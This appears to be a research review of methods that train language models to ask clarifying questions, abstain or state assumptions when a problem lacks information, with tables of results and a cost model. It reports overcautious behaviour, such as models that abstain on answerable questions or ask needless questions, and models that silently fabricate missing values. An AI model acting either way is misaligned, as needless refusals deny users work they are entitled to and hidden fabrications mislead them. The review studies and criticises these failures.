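Learning from traces made the model better at solving problems but about 21 points less likely to ask. Huang and colleagues conclude that the current style of long reasoning conflicts with asking. The training method could also explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning spreads its effect over every token, so a short question at the end of a long trace has little influence on what the model learns. The official model is much more accurate because it was trained far more extensively, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how learning to ask affects problem solving.

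The mix of training examples mattered even more. A version trained only on the responses to incomplete problems asked about every test problem, including the complete ones, and solved none of them. A version trained only on complete problems asked about at most 0.5% of the incomplete ones.

When existing reasoning models asked about a missing premise, a judge model found that 86% to 95% of their questions addressed the gap. This is more encouraging than the results with misleading details, but models may ask mainly when the gap is obvious.

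Tong and colleagues also reward the model for asking questions that nobody answers. On the pay problem, asking for the weekend hours would score 1.0, giving the formula 75 + 12h would score 0.6, and abstaining would score 0.3. Stating an assumed value would score −0.3, and silently inventing one would score −1.0. During training, abstention appeared quickly, while questions and conditional answers became common gradually. This reward gives a question the highest score even if the user can't answer it.

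### The cost of needless questions

If 50 of every 1,000 requests lacked a value, Wang and colleagues' training would increase the justified questions Qwen3-8B asks from about 29 to about 50, and the needless ones from about 1 to about 48. A needless question is usually less harmful than a refusal, because the user can point to the value and continue. It does more harm if the model is working alone on a long task and has to wait for a reply.

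Asking a question can also make a model lose a correct answer. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) interrupted models while they solved complete math problems, had them ask a question, and let a copy of the same model answer it. The researchers intervened only when a probe and a separate scoring model suggested that the reasoning was weak. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points on problems the model had consistently got wrong, but fell by 13.8 points on those it had consistently got right. Across all interventions, the net change was only 0.2 points. The copy had no extra information, so the experiment measures the disruption caused by a question without the benefit of a user's reply.

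Some rewards discourage the model from asking too many questions. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to ask questions while it reasons. A correct answer earns a base reward S. If the model asked n questions, it also earns a bonus of S · H · (5 − n)/4, where H is a judge's rating of the questions' helpfulness from 0 to 1. The total reward can therefore reach 2S with one question but only 1.75S with two.

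The formula discourages a second question but not a needless first one. A correct answer without any question earns only S, so asking once raises the reward even on a complete problem if the judge gives the question any credit. In a test on conversational questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. It also did so on 29.5% of the unambiguous ones, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o.

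Limiting questions too strictly can lower accuracy. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only brevity, accuracy on their math task fell from 32.7% to 25.1%. Rewarding only helpfulness raised the average number of turns from 1.80 to 2.63.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) scores each turn against a list of the missing items. A question that covers all of them earns 1.0, one that covers some earns 0.8, and one that covers none loses 0.8. The model loses 2.0 for answering too early or for asking another question on the last turn instead of answering. On the peso problem, this would penalize the question about the value of gold, but GRIL would reward it and Wang and colleagues would give it a bonus.

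### How simulated users differ from real ones

GRIL's simulated user only ever has to supply one missing fact, and always knows it except in the "I don't know" test. Real users may leave out several things, may not have the information, or may want only a rough estimate. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that turns and response length don't capture how good a question is or how much it burdens the user. A question that takes a second to answer and one that sends the user to look through old pay slips both count as one turn. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, also flags repeated questions, questions about information already given, and too many questions for the improvement they bring.

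Model size is another limit, since the trained models had at most 3 billion parameters in the GRIL experiments and 8 billion in those by Wang and colleagues. A larger model may already ask well when told to, which would leave less for training to improve. Among the Qwen2.5 models, success was 41 points higher with GRIL than with the instruction at 1.5 billion parameters, and 19 points higher at 3 billion.

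Chen and colleagues had people compare their trained model with two other models on GSM8K problems with a missing premise, in about 500 blind comparisons. Participants preferred the trained model to the original reasoning model 52.5% of the time and preferred the original 19.6% of the time. Against an instruction-tuned math model, the figures were closer, at 34.5% and 21.8%. The trained model also needed fewer turns than the original (1.22 versus 2.63). However, there were only eight participants, all from the research group, and they solved test exercises instead of their own problems.

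More realistic training is possible. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated users on human conversations to write what a person would plausibly say next. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) varies how much information is withheld and how many questions the model may ask, then measures the quality of the result and the burden on real users.

Better simulated users won't help if the model doesn't know what to ask them. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies agents that use software tools on a user's behalf. When an identifier was hidden, the agents already asked the user in 76% of cases. A bonus for asking the user to repeat or correct something didn't improve their success on new tasks. The bonus added a signal beyond the ordinary task reward in only a few groups of sampled responses, and the agents mainly struggled to recognize which requirement was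 still unmet.

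## Which gains carry over beyond math

Models trained on math problems with missing values also abstain more often on exam questions and factual questions that have no answer. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers, because many of the test questions labeled out-of-domain are themselves math, many of the others had information deleted in the same way as the training problems, and some tests include no answerable questions. On open-ended requests, the clearest gains come from training on such requests directly. For these requests, stating an assumption may serve the user better than abstaining.

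### Other math problems

Gains carry over most reliably to other math problems, especially those with obvious gaps. Qiu and colleagues used GRIL, their interactive method, to train a small Qwen model on problems from which they had deleted a sentence, then tested it on Fan and colleagues' missing-premise sets. Its detection rate rose from 30% to 99% on formulas with undefined variables and from 49% to 88.7% on stories paired with the wrong question. It rose less, from 45% to 71.8%, on GSM8K problems with one number deleted, even though these were the most similar to the training problems.

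Li and Gu found a similar jump on formulas with undefined symbols. Qwen3-4B never abstained on them before training, but did so on all ten in the test after ten updates on the payphone problem. That problem contains no undefined symbols, so the model can't have learned to recognize this kind of gap from it.

### Exam questions from other subjects

Li and Gu also tested their models on 424 AbstentionBench questions, half of them unanswerable. They call these questions out-of-distribution, but 266 are math questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The other 158 are 78 history questions from MMLU and 80 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

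The table gives the share of questions on which a model either answered correctly or justifiably abstained. The instruction is the two-sentence prompt that the trained models learned to imitate.

| Model | Missing-premise math, untrained → trained | AbstentionBench, untrained | AbstentionBench, instruction only | AbstentionBench, trained on one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.3% → 76.2% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
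| Qwen3-4B | 72.2% → 90.9% | 63.0% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4% → 91.2% | 63.9% | 81.1% | 84.4% |

For Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone accounts for about 15 of the 20 points gained. That makes the transfer less surprising, because the teacher in this method already behaves differently on history and science questions when given the instruction, and the student only has to apply the same change.

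The abstention rate on unanswerable GPQA questions nearly tripled, to 72.5% for Qwen3-4B and 67.5% for Qwen3-8B. These rates come from only 40 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-4B's rate is roughly 57% to 84%. Qwen3-4B scored just 58.8% on GPQA overall, which implies that it solved 18 of the 40 answerable questions.

These questions are hard, so the model would have missed many anyway. But Li and Gu report that longer training on a single problem gradually raises false abstention on GPQA, where the model can mistake its own lack of knowledge for missing information in the question. Qwen3-4B wrongly declined 11 answerable questions across the whole test. If all 11 were from GPQA, it declined more than a quarter of the answerable questions in that set.

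The gaps can be obvious, as in one GPQA item that reads "What is its oscillation frequency?" and offers four formulas without saying what "it" is. The untrained model treated the question as a magnetic resonance problem and chose a formula after 3,576 tokens, while the trained model abstained after 919. A science question that describes the whole experiment but omits one measurement would be a much better test of whether the skill transfers.

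### Whether the training problem's subject matters

Li and Gu conclude that the training problems don't have to be mathematical, because short non-mathematical questions also taught Qwen3-4B to abstain. Their scores for individual subjects suggest that the subject still has some influence. The last column of the next table combines history and science.

| Training example for Qwen3-4B | MMLU math | MMLU history | GPQA | History and science |
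|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payphone call, price missing | 93.2% | 74.4% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Payphone call, complete | 65.4% | 52.6% | 35.0% | 43.7% |
| Five non-math questions, average | 79.5% | 77.7% | 64.2% | 70.9% |
| Request with no question attached | 88.7% | 82.1% | 70.0% | 75.9% |

Training on the payphone problem led to better results on MMLU math than training on any of the non-mathematical examples. On history and science, each of those examples did at least as well as the payphone problem. The differences are small for 158 questions and one training run per example, but they are consistent. A developer whose users ask about many subjects would therefore have some reason to avoid training on math alone.

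Training a model to decline more often could also make it refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Li and Gu tested Qwen3-4B on 64 harmful requests and 64 harmless ones with similar wording. The model refused 60 of the harmful requests (93.8%) before training and 63 (98.4%) after, and it refused none of the harmless ones either time.

### Asking for a missing fact outside math

Qiu and colleagues also tested GRIL on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. They removed premises from both using the same procedure as for math. The table shows changes in percentage points.

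| Test set | Model | Change in detection | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +21.3 | +14.9 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | +2.0 | +8.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +11.1 | +19.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-3B | −1.8 | +18.2 |

Only the smaller model became clearly better at noticing missing information. The larger model's detection barely changed, so its higher success rate must come mostly from what it did after receiving the missing fact or after the program rejected an answer. It may have become better at combining information from several turns, as it did in math, or more used to the format of the exchange.

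Qiu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a general awareness of when an inference is valid. The larger model's detection results don't support that interpretation. The paper also reports no results for complete HotpotQA or CommonsenseQA questions, so the models might ask for more information even when they don't need it.

### Medical questions

Abstention is most obviously valuable in medicine. Gu and colleagues point out that patients often leave out symptoms, test results or medication and still want a concrete recommendation. They tested Judge-Then-Solve on MedIQ, a set of medical diagnosis questions, as well as on history, science and math. The training problems were mainly math, so this tests whether the gains transfer, but the paper reports only averages over all the subjects.

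Those averages limit how poorly the models could have done outside math. The DeepSeek model abstained on 88.5% of unanswerable questions. If half of those questions were from outside math, it abstained on at least 77% of that half, even if all its failures were outside math. The Qwen model averaged 72.4%, so under the same assumption it abstained on at least 45% of the non-math questions.

The models could perform much worse on medical questions than the averages suggest. If a tenth of the unanswerable questions were medical, either model could have failed on all of them and still achieved the published results. False abstention rose to 7.6% and 5.3%, but these are also averages, so it is unclear how often the models would decline to answer a patient who had supplied enough information. Gu and colleagues recommend using the method alongside expert oversight and tests specific to medicine.

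### False premises, outdated facts and unknown facts

A question can have no good answer even though nothing has been deleted from it. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" rests on a false premise, since he won only one. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may have changed since the model was trained. Checking that every needed value is given doesn't reveal either problem. The model should correct the first question and may need to search the web to answer the second, rather than ask the user for more information.

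Song and colleagues tested one of these cases, questions whose answers nobody knows. They used 1,032 of them from the SelfAware collection, such as where all aliens are located. The table compares the models from their math tests, trained with and without unanswerable problems from SUM.

| Model | Refusal, ordinary math only | Refusal, with 10% unanswerable math |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
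| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |

The first three increases are very large, but the test contained only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than a math problem would score 100%. Song and colleagues believe the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. To support this claim, they would need to show that the same models still answer ordinary factual questions.

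Two details suggest that the models learned something cruder. Both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models refused more often on these factual questions than on SUM's own test problems, even though they had trained on SUM. The small math model's refusal rate more than doubled on SelfAware, while it still refused only 1% of SUM's unanswerable problems. An improved ability to spot unanswerable math can't easily explain its extra refusals on factual questions.

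Other kinds of unanswerable questions remain harder for models than missing information, even when the models are trained on them directly. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained their models partly on AbstentionBench, which includes false premises, outdated information and subjective questions, so their gains on it are not evidence of transfer. Despite this training, the models abstained less often on subjective and false-premise questions than on the rest.

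### Interventions triggered by a probe

Probe thresholds often don't carry over even between math datasets, so carrying them over to other subjects is likely to be harder. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested its probe-triggered instruction only on two math datasets, SUM and UMWP.

The method did worse than SURE in a later comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues. That comparison presumably included subjects besides math, because all their reported evaluations used 500 test questions each from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. The result is discouraging, although it comes from a single Qwen model.

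A probe can also filter the finished reply. Li and Gu note that Nguyen and colleagues proposed this for short answers to general-knowledge and reading questions. The filter can block a fabricated answer, but it doesn't stop a reasoning model from using thousands of tokens to produce one.

### Writing tasks with unstated requirements

A request for a lesson plan usually leaves out much more than one fact, and several plans could be acceptable. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained a model directly on this kind of request. Their tasks come from a collection of 519 templates written by 266 professionals in 25 fields, including medicine, law and civil engineering.

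In one task, a teacher wants a plan for teaching math to seven-year-olds. The exchange works as follows:

1. The model sees the goal and the background facts, here the curriculum and an assessment of what the children already know.
2. The researchers hide the recommended procedure and the required form of the result, such as quizzes during the lesson and activities for children at different levels.
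3. The model asks up to five questions. A second language model, playing the user, answers them from the hidden text.
4. GPT-4o writes the plan from the original request and the answers.
5. A judge model checks what share of the hidden output requirements the plan meets.

During training, a question earns a reward of 1 if the simulated user needs at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues chose this reward because a score for the finished document would give little information about which question had helped.

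The trained Qwen2.5-7B met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% before training and 51% when GPT-4o asked the questions. After supervised training on synthetic conversations, scores fell to 46% for Qwen and 47% for GPT-4o. The next table gives results by field.

| Who asks the questions | Social science | Technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; GPT-4o writes at once | 46% | 41% | 40% |
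| GPT-4o | 56% | 50% | 57% |
| o3-mini | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 65% | 48% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rewards | 83% | 53% | 71% |

The gains were large in social science and the humanities, but in technology the trained model did about as well as o3-mini, which had no special training. Huang and colleagues suggest that technical tasks are more procedural and so need less clarification of context.

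Asking questions helped overall, but it would help many real users less than it did in the test. The simulated user can see the exact requirements the judge later uses to grade the document, so a broad question can reveal many of them. For example, one question from the trained model begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework". The simulated user can answer from the hidden procedure, but a real teacher might reply that they wanted the model to work that out.

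The reward also doesn't penalize questions, and every task withholds some information, so the training teaches the model what to ask but not whether to ask. A fairer test would include complete requests and deduct points for each question.

Three annotators with graduate-level backgrounds preferred the trained model's work to o3-mini's in 30 side-by-side comparisons. They preferred its questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%. For outlines of the final document, the figures were 50% and 22%. However, the annotators rated questions by how inspiring they would be in a brainstorming session, not by how easily a busy user could answer them.

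### Agents acting on incomplete instructions

The transfer tests of AbstentionOPSD, GRIL, Judge-Then-Solve and SUM training all use questions that the model replies to in text. An agent that writes software or uses tools must handle incomplete instructions differently, because it has more ways to fill in missing information and can do damage before anyone reads its reply.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to add a login page to a website, but doesn't say which framework to use, what color the button should be, or whether to keep existing user accounts. The agent can find the framework by reading the code, and it can choose a color and mention the choice. It should ask before deleting any accounts. A model that learned from math problems to stop at the first missing detail would be useless to this user, because it would stop at the framework.

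In experiments reported in *Not Every User Says It All*, agents were usually willing to ask but had trouble recognizing which requirement was still unmet. The pay problem, by contrast, has only one unmet requirement to find.

### When a stated assumption is better

Most of the training methods treat an assumption as a failure, which is reasonable when the model hides the assumption. Gu and colleagues argue that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, an unsupported answer can do more harm than a refusal. Li and Gu add that a fluent, authoritative explanation can hide that information was missing.

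One of Li and Gu's examples of failure is an answer that openly states its assumption. The problem asks for the total cost of a man's physical therapy over six weeks at $125 per hour. The untrained Qwen3-4B identified the number of sessions per week and their length as missing. It then assumed a single one-hour session per week, calculated $750, and repeated the assumption in a note at the end. The judge marked this as an unsupported answer, and the paper describes the $750 as fabricated.

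The trained model replied that the information was insufficient and named the same two missing facts. Neither reply would mislead a careful reader, and some users would prefer the first because they could double the figure for two sessions a week. But the assumption of one session a week is weak, because many patients go more often. A formula would have been better than either reply: $750 times the number of sessions per week times the hours per session.

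The example also affects how to interpret the method's results. After training, the model rarely answered once it had identified a gap. Some of the answers that training eliminated were silent fabrications and others were evidently conditional answers that a user might have wanted, but the published counts don't separate the two.

The case for stating assumptions is strongest when the missing information is a preference. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that in open-ended tasks, the missing premises are often subjective goals and trade-offs rather than one correct fact. A user who asks for a summary without giving a length may not have a length in mind until they see a draft. Asking for a length forces a decision they didn't want to make, whereas a one-page summary with an offer to write a longer one gives them something to react to.

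Tsvilodub and colleagues, who train models to abstain, also say that a model should decline only in critical cases, not whenever a request is underspecified. But relying on defaults has limits. In the writing experiment, when GPT-4o wrote at once, its documents met fewer than half of the professionals' requirements in each of the three fields. Those requirements were detailed, and GPT-4o did not necessarily state its assumptions, but an expert's unstated preferences are evidently hard to guess.

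### Comparing the costs of asking, assuming and abstaining

The choice depends on how likely the assumption is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Let d be the chance that the default assumption is right, and s the chance that the user notices a wrong one in time. Fixing it then costs F, and leaving it unnoticed costs W. A question costs q, the user can answer it with probability u, and abstaining costs a. The expected costs are:

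- Assuming: (1 − d)(sF + (1 − s)W)
- Asking: q + (1 − u)a
- Abstaining: a

Stating an assumption helps by raising s. The table shows three requests with made-up numbers, measured in minutes of the user's time. A question takes up 1 minute, and abstaining takes up 3 because the user has to get the result another way. The user can answer the question 90% of the time.

| | Summary, no length given | Pay for a wage claim, no weekend hours | Deleting old files, no cutoff date |
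|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the default is right (d) | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| Cost if noticed in time (F) | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Cost if unnoticed (W) | 5 | 60 | 600 |
| Chance of noticing, silent / stated (s) | 50% / 90% | 10% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| **Assume silently** | 0.7 | 37.9 | 30 |
| **State the assumption** | 0.5 | 4.8 | 30 |
| **Ask** | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Abstain** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For the summary, stating an assumption works best. For the wage claim, stating the assumption prevents most of the harm from a wrong guess, but asking is still better because the guess is so likely to be wrong. For the files, asking is best even though the default is right 95% of the time, because the agent would delete the files before the user could object to a stated assumption.

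Asking is better than abstaining when u > q/a, which here means that the user has more than a one-in-three chance of knowing the answer. If the worker kept no record of her weekend hours, asking her would only waste a minute. The formula 75 + 12h would help her more, because it requires no assumption and shows her how much each hour is worth. In a conversation, an abstention that names the missing value is almost the same as a question.

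A model also can't be certain that anything is missing. Let m be the probability that something is, and suppose a needless question still takes a minute. For the wage claim, asking is better than stating an assumption when 1 + 0.3m < 4.83m, or when m is above about 22%. The threshold is about 3% for the files, and asking is never worthwhile for the summary.

The rewards used in math training don't account for differences between requests, such as deleting files and writing a summary. Judge-Then-Solve's theoretical cutoff for abstaining, about 66% for an accurate model, is much too high for deleting files, and abstaining on the summary would be a poor choice at any cutoff.

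A long task can combine all three situations. If a software project leaves 20 minor choices open, each like the length of the summary, asking about all of them would take 26 minutes of the user's time, while stating the assumptions would take about 9. The second figure would actually be somewhat higher, because users are less likely to notice one bad assumption in a list of 20. Even so, the agent would do better to list its minor choices briefly and ask only about the few choices that the user couldn't easily undo.
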